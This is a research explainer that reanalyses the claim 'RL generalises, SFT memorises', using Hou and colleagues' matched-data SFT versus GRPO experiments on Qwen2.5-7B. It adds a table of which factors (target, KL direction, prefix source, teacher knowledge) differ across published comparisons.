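A common summary is that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suspected that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. In their setup, GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt, but the usual SFT dataset had only one.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and reading in other languages. The base model averaged 33.8% and the GRPO model 43.8%. The table shows the results of SFT on answers from the GRPO model, the stronger Qwen3-14B, or both.

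| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per prompt | As many answers as GRPO sampled |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO model | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Best mixture | 40.1% | 44.4% |

Matching the amount of data closed almost all of the gap when the answers came from the GRPO model, but only about a fifth of it when they came from Qwen3-14B. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the GRPO model, scored slightly above GRPO, but the difference was about the size of the statistical error.

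Repeating a smaller set of answers to match the training compute gave lower scores, so the variety of the answers mattered. Hou and colleagues had another model label the solution methods and found 132 in the set with eight GRPO answers per prompt, compared with 101 in the set with one. Forward KL can only cover methods that appear in the training data. The larger sets also contained about 98,000 wrong answers and 40,000 correct ones, which supports the finding that a wrong solution can still teach useful steps.

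SFT can therefore generalise as well as reinforcement learning, but in the clearest case it did so by copying a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the SFT loss can transfer this ability, but not that SFT could have produced it without reinforcement learning.

Two of the twelve benchmarks also account for most of the gap in the one-answer comparison. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the Qwen3-14B student scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it must have failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, GRPO's lead over SFT on its own answers shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.6, and its lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 to 3.0. In mathematics, GRPO and both kinds of SFT averaged between 50% and 51% even with one answer per prompt. Hou and colleagues did not measure pass@k.

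### What each comparison varies

The comparisons that made the KL explanation popular changed the target, the loss, the prefix source and the teacher's knowledge at once. In the table, "changed" under direction includes a switch from forward KL to RLVR without a penalty, which has no fixed KL target. Under prefix source, "changed" means that one method used stored text and the other used text the current student had just written.

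| Comparison | Target | Direction | Prefix source | Teacher knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR or distillation from R1 (Yue and colleagues; DeepSeek's 32B models) | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation (Qwen3) | Changed | Unknown | Same | Changed |
| RLVR or SFT on the base model's correct answers (Chaudhry; Kim and colleagues) | Same only with a vanishing KL penalty | Changed | Changed | No teacher |
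| RLVR or SFT on the RLVR model's answers (Kim and colleagues; Hou and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Changed | Only what RLVR had found |
| SFT on answers from QwQ-32B or R1 (Kim and colleagues) | Changed | Same | Same | Changed |
| GRPO or MARA, both with reverse KL (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Changed | Same | Same | No teacher |
| Forward or reverse KL to one teacher (Tang and Yang; Piskorz and colleagues) | Same | Changed | Same | Same |
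| Teacher or student prefixes with one teacher (Tang and Yang; Piskorz and colleagues) | Same | Same | Changed | Same |
| Updates from correct answers only or wrong answers only (Zhu, Xia and colleagues) | Same | Same | Same | No teacher |
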